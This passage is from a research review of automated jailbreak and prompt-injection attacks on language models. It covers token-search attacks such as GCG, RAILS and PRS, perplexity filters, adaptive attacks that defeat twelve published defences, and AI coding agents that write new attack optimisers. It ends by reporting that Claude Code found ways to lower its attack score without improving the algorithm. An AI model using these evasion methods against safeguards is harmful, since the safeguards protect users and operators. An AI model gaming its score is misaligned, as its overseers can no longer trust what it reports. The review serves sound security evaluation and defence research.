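| Full RAILS | 80% ± 2 |
| Full RAILS, one final prompt instead of several | 78% ± 3 |
| Full RAILS without its special loss | 77% ± 1 |

With the same objective, random search did about as well as GCG. The special loss, which penalises the first departure from the target opening especially heavily, added only about three points. Most of the improvement came from how RAILS picks its final prompt, which, like the reward in *REINFORCE*, relies on checking the model's actual replies. RAILS stores every candidate and selects 100, half for their low loss and half from random points in the search. It then generates the model's replies to these and uses a judge to find the prompts that work.

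Nurlanov and colleagues highlight success rates that overstate the difference between RAILS and GCG, such as 90.2% against 43.9% on Llama 2. RAILS could try up to 20 prompts per request, and the GCG figure comes from other researchers' experiments. The RAILS rates are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests that it was tested on only 41 requests.

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) introduced an earlier gradient-free method, prompt-based random search (PRS). Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tested it on ten open models in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. PRS succeeded on 89% of requests on average, compared with 28% for GCG. But PRS also places the request and suffix inside a long human-written template and uses a judge to check full replies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of random search.

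One likely reason GCG gains so little from its gradient is that it tests 512 candidates at every step, and that many random swaps will usually include a few good ones. An image has far too many values for random changes to work this well, so the gradient is much more valuable for pixels and soft prompts than for short strings of tokens.

Searching without a gradient also makes it easy to attack several models with different tokenisers at once, because each model can tokenise the same candidate text in its own way. Nurlanov and colleagues optimised suffixes on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together, then tried them on commercial models from 2023 and 2024. The suffixes succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 51.2% to Gemini Pro 1.5, compared with best single-model rates of 70.7% and 31.7%. On GPT-4 Turbo, the rate was only 12.2%, slightly below the 14.6% from Llama 2 alone. Replacing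 Llama 2 with Llama 3 in the trio raised it to 22.0%, but with 41 requests that is only three more successes than the best single model achieved.

### Which text counts as a fair attack

Text has no natural counterpart to the limit on pixel changes in image attacks, and Mazeika and colleagues describe automated red teaming as a problem in which any input is allowed. Results are therefore hard to compare, because one attack may use gibberish and another fluent sentences, and one may need far more computation than the other.

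Boreiko and colleagues proposed a limit for text, based on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in ordinary writing. They counted these pairs, called bigrams, in a collection of about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts. The probability P of a token given the previous one is the number of times the pair occurs, divided by the number of times the first token occurs. They added one to each pair's count so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. For a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, the perplexity is:

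$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

The filter allows a prompt only if this value stays below 38,276 in every window. The threshold is set high enough to let through 99.9% of natural text. Suppose common pairs have a probability of one in a hundred and very rare ones one in ten million. A window with three rare pairs and four common ones has a perplexity of about 13,900 and passes. With four rare pairs and three common ones, the perplexity is about 72,000, so the filter rejects the prompt. An attack can therefore use some very rare pairs, but not too many close together.

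Many earlier filters used a language model to calculate perplexity. Counting pairs takes almost no computation, gives the same result whichever chatbot is being attacked, and shows which pairs made a prompt suspicious. Boreiko and colleagues also worried that a filter based on a language model would slow every step of an attack. Models might then look robust only because thorough testing took too much computation.

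The rest of the proposal covers the test conditions. The attacker sends one message, the model has a system prompt with safety instructions, and the researchers report the total number of arithmetic operations needed to create the attack. Unlike running time, this count doesn't depend on the hardware. These conditions may partly explain why ordinary GCG succeeded on only 9% of requests to Llama 3 8B here, compared with 35% in the *REINFORCE* experiments.

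The published versions of GCG and PRS almost always failed the filter, so Boreiko and colleagues adapted each attack to it. For example, they restricted GCG to swaps that would pass. The table gives success rates in percent for the original attacks without the filter and the adapted attacks with it.

| Attack | Ten models, original | Ten models, adapted | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, adapted |
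|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89 | 82 | 82 | 63 |
| GCG | 28 | 24 | 36 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | 22 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| BEAST | 10 | 10 | 3 | 5 |

The filter lowers the averages of the two strongest attacks by only a few points once they are adapted to it. A tester without the adapted versions would have concluded that the filter stops both attacks. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks that search over tokens clearly beat those in which a language model writes the prompt, even when the text has to look reasonably natural. That advantage is mostly due to PRS, which uses a hand-written template. GCG's adapted average is only five points above AutoDAN's, and AutoDAN beat GCG by a clear margin on two of the ten models.

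A stricter perplexity limit stops more attacks. When Nurlanov and colleagues tried a filter that would also block 5% of real users' prompts, the attack success rate on Llama 2 fell to 38% for RAILS and 14% for GCG. Few companies would want to block that many legitimate prompts.

The bigram limit is better understood as a model of what a simple filter would let through than as a counterpart to the pixel limit. Nonsense can pass if each pair of tokens is common, and the prompt doesn't have to resemble any original. The lack of resemblance matters less for jailbreaks than it would for image classifiers, because the model should refuse a harmful request however the attacker phrases it.

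How much such a filter helps also depends on the model it protects. On Llama 2 7B, PRS had relied heavily on pairs of tokens that never occurred in the collection, and its success rate fell by 19 points when it was adapted to the limit. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the pairs it used were already more ordinary without any limit, and its success rate fell only from 97% to 96%.

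## Twelve defences tested by gradients, search, reinforcement learning and people

Boreiko and colleagues' perplexity filter looked effective until they adapted the attacks to it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

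The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers, and the study's approach comes from that work.

### How defences for image classifiers failed

Defensive distillation, an early way of training more robust classifiers, cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) then designed three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without the defence.

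Other researchers tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors and defeated them all. One, a neural network trained to spot altered pictures of digits, caught 98% of attacks by someone unaware of it but none by an attacker who knew its weights and optimised against it. The second attacker had to alter the pictures only about 10% more than the first.

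In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. The researchers broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

One defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random choice is a poor guide to the next, and the developers had dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues simply averaged the gradient over several random transformations t₁ to t_k:

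$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(t_i(x))$$

If five random choices give a pixel gradients of +3, −1, +2, −2 and +3, the average is +1, so raising that pixel's value should increase the loss on most pictures the classifier might see. The attack that averages gradients this way reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, compared with 32.8% under the developers' strongest attack.

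Other defences included a step with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression. For these, the attacker runs the real step forwards but computes the gradient as if a similar, smooth function had replaced it. Compression barely changes a picture, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if it changed nothing. Rando and colleagues' tokenizer shortcut for Chameleon uses a related idea.

Adversarial training can also fail if the attacks used in training are weak. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack, but attacks copied from another model reduced accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially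 trained network, without the encoding, still classified 47% of pictures correctly under attack, close to what its developers had claimed.

The share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless broke all thirteen recent defences they examined, using only well-known techniques. Many developers had tested with an attack that beat an earlier defence, without redesigning it for their own. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They contacted the developers before publishing. One team did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

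### One loop, four attackers

Developers of defences for language models have mostly tested them on fixed lists of attack strings, or with weak optimisers that ignore the defence. Nasr and colleagues wanted stronger tests, and they describe all their attacks as versions of one loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores them by running the defended system, selects the most promising, and uses them to update the next proposals.

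| Attacker | Who or what writes the inputs | What guides the next attempt | Defences attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCG | The model's loss | RPO |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model whose weights change during the attack | A numerical score designed for each defence | RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel |
| Search | A language model with fixed weights | Earlier attempts, with the system's responses and a rating | The other eight |
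| People | Contestants | The agent's visible reasoning and actions | The other eight |

The study distinguishes three levels of access: white-box, black-box with output token probabilities, and black-box with only the finished text. The reinforcement-learning attack needed output probabilities because it used the probability of a target text. The search could work from the system's text and actions, although against detectors it also received their confidence scores.

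The reinforcement learning attack used a language model without safety training as the attacker, and the researchers gave it the methods section of each defence's paper. Each session had five rounds, in which the attacker wrote an input, received the reply and the score, and reflected on them before trying again. The researchers ran 32 sessions per sample and used the results to adjust the attacker's weights to favour inputs that scored better than the rest of their group. Against Data Sentinel, the scores stayed low until the attacker found a few partial successes, then rose abruptly.

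The search attack is an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a varied pool of candidate texts and shows some of them, with their results, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes new candidates. Another language model rates each result from 1 to 10. A record of success or failure alone would not distinguish attempts that nearly succeeded from those that came nowhere close.

### What the defences do

The twelve defences fall into four families. RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks. The researchers tested the others mainly against prompt injections in outside text, such as an email the model reads.

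| Family | Defence | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds optimised text that makes the model more likely to refuse |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt its own processing of harmful content |
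| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in the part of the prompt reserved for data |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer replies that ignore such instructions |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard | Use small classifiers to flag suspicious text |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Flags suspicious text with Google's proprietary filter |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the outside text |
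| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy request and looks for the same actions |

MELON runs the agent again without the user's request. If the agent takes the same action, the outside text probably caused it.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a defence that works on the model's internal vectors. A frozen copy of the original model produces vectors h₀, and the model under training produces h. In simplified form, training lowers this loss:

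$$a\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x),h(x))\big) + b\,\lVert h_0(u)-h(u)\rVert$$

Here x is a text with harmful content, u is an ordinary text, and a and b weight the two terms. The first term lowers the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for harmful content and the original ones, so that the later layers can no longer use them to continue the reply. The second term keeps the vectors for ordinary text where they were. The model doesn't need a separate monitor or have to detect a particular jailbreak, and its developers reported robustness to many attacks absent from its training.

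Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, train models to tell a user's instructions from outside data. In one example, the user wants a recipe, and the data contains the word "Omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The desired reply, y_w, gives the recipe, and the undesired reply, y_l, answers the question. Training minimises:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

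In this formula, π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, β sets how strongly changes count, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1. If training doubles the probability of the recipe and divides that of the yoga answer by 100, the bracket is about 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.46.

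An earlier version of the method, *SecAlign* (2024), always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore the last instruction they read, even when it was the user's. Chen and colleagues put about half the injections at the beginning and used the original model's own answers as the training replies. They tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated emails, messages and bookings. Varying the position raised the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against the defended model and 14.7% against the undefended one.

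### Success rates with and without adaptation

The gradient attack succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests against RPO, and reinforcement learning succeeded on 98%. Reinforcement learning also succeeded in every case tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the target model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

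*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) had already broken models defended by Circuit Breakers every time, a month after the defence appeared, by making a few simple changes to an existing embedding attack. That attack needed control of the model's embeddings, whereas the reinforcement learning attack produced ordinary text. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 23% for the reward-based version of GCG.

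The reward for these attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers included the HarmBench classifier's score. An attacker can learn to exploit a classifier's mistakes, as GBRT did, and Nasr and colleagues warn about this. In one StruQ experiment, the attacker raised its score by repeating the target text in its own input, which made the model likely to echo it but revealed nothing about the defence.

The researchers ran the search attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. The table gives percentages. The fixed attack is a standard template from the benchmark.

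| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
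| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

(For Protect AI, the researchers left out some tasks that the filter made impossible for the attacker.)

The fixed attack template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who used it to test a new defence on that model would have measured an attack success rate of 0% whether or not the defence did anything. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the same undefended model.

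Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro support this, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. A 28-point difference over 80 scenarios is unlikely to be due to chance, although the search ran only once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs. The researchers expect that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

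PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks when using it. Part of its apparent robustness may come from flagging too much harmless text. Nasr and colleagues say that all the filters substantially reduce usefulness, but PromptGuard barely reduced it and also stopped very few attacks.

Meta-SecAlign's results changed most between the two kinds of test. The fixed template succeeded 5% of the time in this set-up, and the search 96%. The training did raise the median number of queries before the first success, from 14 for the original Llama 3.3 to 37, but that would be little obstacle to an attacker who can send a few dozen messages.

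### A crowd against one algorithm

More than 500 people took part in the human test, a contest with $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote the outside text, watched the agent reason and act on it, then revised the text. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter successful texts earned more points.

In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison treats all the contestants as a single attacker. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two.

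The search also ran only once per scenario, while many people could each start with different ideas. A fairer test would run the search from scratch as many times as there were contestants. The contest shows that a varied crowd finds attacks that one run of this algorithm misses, but it is only weak evidence that a skilled person is better than the algorithm.

The study also reports how many of the contestants' submissions succeeded. These are the percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with one pair of user and attacker tasks per defence:

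| Defence | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 28.8 | 43.7 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Protect AI | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| PromptGuard | 9.3 | 23.8 |
| MELON | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Contestants had a reason to keep resubmitting shorter versions of a text that worked, so one discovery could produce many successes. The recorded rates therefore don't show that Spotlighting and PromptGuard helped the attackers. The tasks also differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Still, MELON seems to have made successful attacks rarer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and MELON, the recorded rate was 0.0%, although Nasr and colleagues say that people beat every challenge. Successes may have been too rare to show up after rounding.

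### Why people still matter for text

Nasr and colleagues stress that this reverses the situation with images. Nobody can work out by hand how to change 150,000 pixel values, but PGD does it in seconds. With text, people can use what they know about how instructions, documents and workplaces function, and an attack can take any form that the system accepts. Nasr and colleagues compare testing language models to computer security, where experts often write attacks for one target.

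In its appendix, the paper calls gradient attacks brittle because the attacker has to convert continuous embeddings back into tokens. That explanation fits PEZ and rounded soft prompts better than it fits GCG. GCG tests real tokens at every step, and poor gradient estimates are a bigger problem for it than conversion.

The study contains little evidence that gradients are unreliable. The researchers used GCG on only one defence, RPO, where it came within two points of reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues' tests of Meta-SecAlign are more informative. GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time against their 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 98.1% against the undefended one. A developer who relied on GCG alone would have expected the defence to stop about half of all attacks, but it stopped almost none of the study's search attacks. The two tests used different tasks, though, so the gap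 is only a rough measure of the difference between the attacks.

Gradients are also impractical for many of these systems, even with access to the weights, because an agent that calls several tools in turn is not one differentiable function. The search only requires observing what the system does.

The search's success weakens Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A single program defeated defences with quite different designs, because the language model writing the attacks could respond to whatever the system did. Giving the search a description of the defence still helped, raising its success rate against MELON on Llama 3.3 from 76% to 95%. Only the attack with the description was fully adaptive by Athalye and colleagues' definition, which requires the attacker to use knowledge of the defence.

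### Budgets, combined defences and later tests

The twelve defences can't be ranked by their success rates, because the researchers used different test sets, models, attacks and measures of success. For example, the 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers measures harmful replies, while the 96% against Meta-SecAlign measures actions by an agent.

The researchers also tested most defences one at a time, while a company can use several together. They combined only Meta-SecAlign with other defences, pairing it with each of those tested on AgentDojo. Adding PIGuard to Meta-SecAlign reduced the search's success rate from 96% to 64%, but PIGuard did just as well with the original Llama 3.3, at 61%. Meta-SecAlign did seem to help when combined with MELON, as the rate was 84% with it and 95% without it. These results don't support the idea that weak defences always add up to a strong one, but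 they cover only a few of the possible combinations.

Nasr and colleagues set no firm limit on the attacker's computing power. Athalye and colleagues had defended this choice for images by arguing that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. That argument is convincing when the attacker can run the model privately, but weaker for a commercial service, where every attempt costs money and may attract attention. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget. No model in that test was fully robust, but the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro of 2025 had resisted no attacks at all. The attacks and scenarios differ, so some of this gap may not reflect progress.

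The difference between fixed and adaptive tests also depends on the strength of the adaptive attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed and best adaptive attacks against a range of defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 11.5 points. These gaps are much smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found for Meta-SecAlign, so a developer who tests with a weak adaptive attack can still greatly overestimate a defence.

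Some of the defences' developers have accepted the criticism. Chen and colleagues now cite the study and write that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". David Wagner, one of Chen's colleagues, had helped break the image defences of 2017 and 2018. The developers of *SecAlign* had already said that they did not consider it a complete solution. Chawin Sitawarin, who helped develop StruQ, was on Nasr and colleagues' team and built the search attack.

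The study left out systems such as CaMeL, which may do better. In these systems, the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text, so an injected instruction can't add a step to the plan. Nasr and colleagues excluded them because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They also objected that such systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. Without them, though, the study can't support a general claim that defences against prompt injection fail. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for attacking defences that control an agent's actions, and describes these defences' resistance to strong adaptive attacks as an open question.

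Ordinary software outside the model has held up in at least one narrower test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to make a model reveal secrets the researchers had placed in it. All the defences that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. The filter's task was unusually easy, because the developer knew exactly which secrets to look for. Software can't as easily check whether an email an agent is about to send matches what the user wanted.

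## Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

The search attack on the twelve defences used a language model to write prompts. In *Claudini*, published in March 2026 and revised since, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues instead had AI agents write the algorithms that compute prompts. One of these algorithms succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model that Chen and colleagues had trained to ignore injected instructions.

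### A loop that writes optimisers

The agents were coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can read files, write programs and run them. Panfilov and colleagues gave them the code of 33 published attacks and the attacks' scores on a common test. Most of these attacks swap tokens, as GCG does, while eight use a continuous relaxation and four use no gradients. Each round of the loop then went as follows.

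1. The agent reads the earlier methods, their scores and its own log.
2. It writes a new optimiser as a working program.
3. A script runs the optimiser on a few target strings. The model, the length of the suffix and the amount of computation are fixed, and the optimiser may not change them.
4. The agent records the new method and what to try next, and the loop starts again.

Panfilov and colleagues call their loop "autoresearch", a name Andrej Karpathy had used for a similar loop in which agents improve the training of a small language model. Their loop produces a program that anyone with a model's weights can run on other models and targets, whereas an attack like PAIR produces a text that works on one request.

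The script measures computation in arithmetic operations, counting 2N per token for a forward pass through a model with N parameters and 4N for a backward pass. With 7 billion parameters and 50 tokens, a forward pass takes 0.7 trillion operations. The final tests allowed 10¹⁷ operations per attack, or about 143,000 such passes. GCG would complete about 277 steps if it tested 512 candidates in each, whereas gradient descent on a single mixture of tokens would complete about 48,000. Because this budget is fixed, an agent can't improve its score just by letting a program run longer, and an optimiser that wastes computation scores badly.

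### Why the targets were random

In the main experiment, the suffix had to make a model output ten tokens drawn at random. The score, L̄, was the token-forcing loss averaged over the ten tokens.

The model produces the whole string with probability e^(−10L̄). This is about 30% at a loss of 0.12 and less than one in a billion at a loss of 2.12.

Making a chatbot output ten unrelated tokens is a clean test of an optimiser because knowledge about jailbreaks doesn't help. Attacks that seek harmful replies often rely on such knowledge. Some give extra weight to the word "Sure", some penalise refusals and some ask a judge which replies are harmful. Safety training also hardly matters in this test, since the model has no reason to refuse, and success is easy to measure without a judge.

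Panfilov and colleagues removed most of the jailbreak-specific parts from the earlier methods before comparing them. They warn that a method that scored poorly may still work well as a jailbreak. For example, the reward-based version of GCG ranked near last, although it had clearly beaten ordinary GCG on HarmBench requests.

### From small models to Meta-SecAlign

The agents developed their methods on small open models. The scores cover Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, plus two models that the agents never used. Panfilov and colleagues then ran the finished algorithms, unchanged, on Meta-SecAlign-70B. In each test, a user asked for help with a document that contained an instruction to print a particular word. The attack added a suffix to that instruction and succeeded if the model printed the word.

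The best algorithms succeeded in 100% of cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after tuning. Only the algorithms were carried over from the small models. They computed a new suffix for each test using Meta-SecAlign's own weights, so this was a white-box attack, not a transfer attack of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues studied. But the agents had developed the algorithms on a task that involved neither injected instructions nor a defence, so the higher success rate can't be due to a weakness of Meta-SecAlign that the agents found during the design process.

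Many of the suffixes contained readable fragments that resembled instructions a person might write, even though the search did not reward readability. Panfilov and colleagues connect this to a finding by Boreiko and colleagues that suffixes against adversarially trained models are easier to interpret and use fewer rare token sequences.

Two details of the test make the 100% less alarming than it looks. The program gave Meta-SecAlign the suffix as a list of tokens, but a real attacker has to plant text, which a tokeniser may split into different tokens. For example, it may read the consecutive tokens "sun" and "flower" as the single token "sunflower", so the model receives a suffix that the search never tested. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their suffixes may not survive this. They also ran the model with its weights rounded to four bits to save memory, which can slightly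 change its behaviour.

In separate runs aimed directly at an open safety classifier, the agents designed attacks that evaded it considerably more often than existing methods did.

### What the best methods recombine

Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm among the agents' methods. The agents mostly combined published ideas and adjusted the settings. Version 63 from Claude Code's run, which always succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, combines a continuous relaxation called ADC with a way of rescaling gradients.

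ADC, from 2024, optimizes several mixtures of tokens in parallel by gradient descent with momentum. At each position of the suffix, about 2ʷ tokens may share the weight, where w is a running average of how many target tokens the model still gets wrong. The limit is 256 tokens when w is eight, 8 when w is three, and a single token when w is zero. The mixtures therefore turn into real text gradually as the attack gets closer to its goal, so less is lost when the program finally rounds them.

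The gradient scaling comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*. They noticed that in text attacks, as in transfer attacks on image classifiers, the available gradient only roughly predicts how a change will affect the target. Researchers had spent years making surrogate gradients more useful, so Li and colleagues tried two of the resulting techniques on text.

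One was the Skip Gradient Method, published in 2020 for image classifiers. Most modern networks consist of blocks that add something to their input z instead of replacing it, so the output of a block is z + R(z). The gradient of the loss then reaches z by two routes, one directly and one through R. The method multiplies the second part by a number γ between 0 and 1:

$$\nabla_{z}L = \nabla_{z'}L + \gamma\left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{z'}L, \qquad z' = z + R(z)$$

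In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two parts of the gradient pointed in conflicting directions in most blocks. Suppose the direct route contributes +1.0 to one entry of the gradient and the route through R contributes −0.6. That entry is 0.4 in the ordinary gradient, but 0.7 when γ is one half. Li and colleagues also swapped in internal vectors from altered prompts and found that the direct route had much more influence on the loss, which explains why favouring it gives a better estimate of a token swap's effect.

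The other technique, the Intermediate Level Attack, replaces the gradient at an inner layer with the direction in which an earlier attack moved that layer's output. It did not work when Li and colleagues copied it unchanged. On Llama-2, this direction predicted the loss less well than the gradient did. The technique helped once they applied it to the vector of a single token instead of the whole layer. The table shows results on 100 AdvBench requests. An exact match means that the model produced the target opening word for word, and the HarmBench classifier judged whether the full reply was harmful.

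| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Exact match | Harmful reply | Time per suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, original settings | 60% | 44% | 85 minutes |
| GCG, far fewer candidates | 54% | 38% | 3 minutes |
| With gradient scaling | 72% | 62% | 3 minutes |
| With the intermediate-level technique, copied | 44% | Not reported | Not reported |
| With the intermediate-level technique, adapted | 70% | 59% | 3 minutes |
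| With scaling and the adapted technique | 87% | 68% | 3 minutes |

Gradient scaling's path from vision to language is therefore well documented. It began in attacks on image classifiers, Li and colleagues adapted it to GCG, which swaps tokens, and the agents then adapted it to a continuous relaxation. The intermediate-level technique has a weaker record. In Panfilov and colleagues' test with random targets, gradient scaling lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.23, while the adapted intermediate-level technique on its own raised it to 4.92.

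It is less clear whether momentum came from image attacks. Some versions of the agents' best attacks on the safety classifier smoothed gradients over several steps, much as transferable image attacks do, and ADC also uses momentum. But momentum is a standard tool for training neural networks, so text attacks could have adopted it from there. Li and colleagues cite the image attack that popularised its use in attacks, but they do not adapt that attack.

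### Tuning, the library and other agents

An agent that tries a hundred programs will also try a hundred combinations of settings, such as step sizes. To test whether better settings alone explained the gains, Panfilov and colleagues tuned 25 earlier methods with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings automatically, running 100 trials on each. The table gives the average loss on random targets that neither Optuna nor the agents had seen. The agents also had not worked on the last two models in the table.

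| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAILS (no gradient) | 12.71 | 11.11 | 17.37 | 13.34 | 10.52 | 13.01 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
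| GCG with Li and colleagues' changes, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Claude Code, version 63 | 0.41 | 4.70 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2.14 |
| Claude Code, version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

With better tuning, the 2023 version of GCG performs as well as the two best later methods in their published form, so some of the apparent progress since then may only reflect an untuned baseline. Panfilov and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new attack to compare it with tuned versions of competing attacks.

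But tuning explains only part of what the agents achieved. Version 63, which is ADC with scaled gradients and new settings, beat tuned ADC on all five models. Tuning alone improved ADC on Qwen2.5-7B but made it worse on the other four, which suggests that Optuna had fitted the settings to Qwen.

The agents' methods have a similar bias. According to the paper, the run that produced version 63 targeted Qwen2.5-7B. The methods did far better on that model than on Llama-2-7B, where both versions in the table did worse than even untuned GCG. They also did very well on Llama-3-8B, which the agents had never used, so they work by exploiting more than the quirks of one model. Still, a developer who wanted to test Llama-2 would have been better off with a tuned GCG.

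The agents also did better when they had more earlier methods to draw on. An agent with access to all of them reached a loss of 0.12, while one that started from GCG alone got no lower than 2.12. An agent built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same combination as Claude Code, ADC with gradient scaling, and only the settings differed. Both results suggest that the agents were good at finding published components that work together but much less good at inventing new ones. Panfilov and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, because their loop only allowed complete test runs, whereas a person would also test half-formed ideas and investigate why an attack had failed.

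*AutoRISE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that write attack strategies rather than optimisers. An agent that could only adjust parameters did worst, one that could choose from a fixed library did better, and one that could rewrite the whole attack program did best. The comparison used only one target, GPT-4.1.

### Gaming the score

In one run against the safety classifier, Claude Code wrote 189 versions of the attack algorithm. The best legitimate version reduced the loss from 4.56 to 1.19. Claude Code then found two ways to lower the loss without improving the algorithm.

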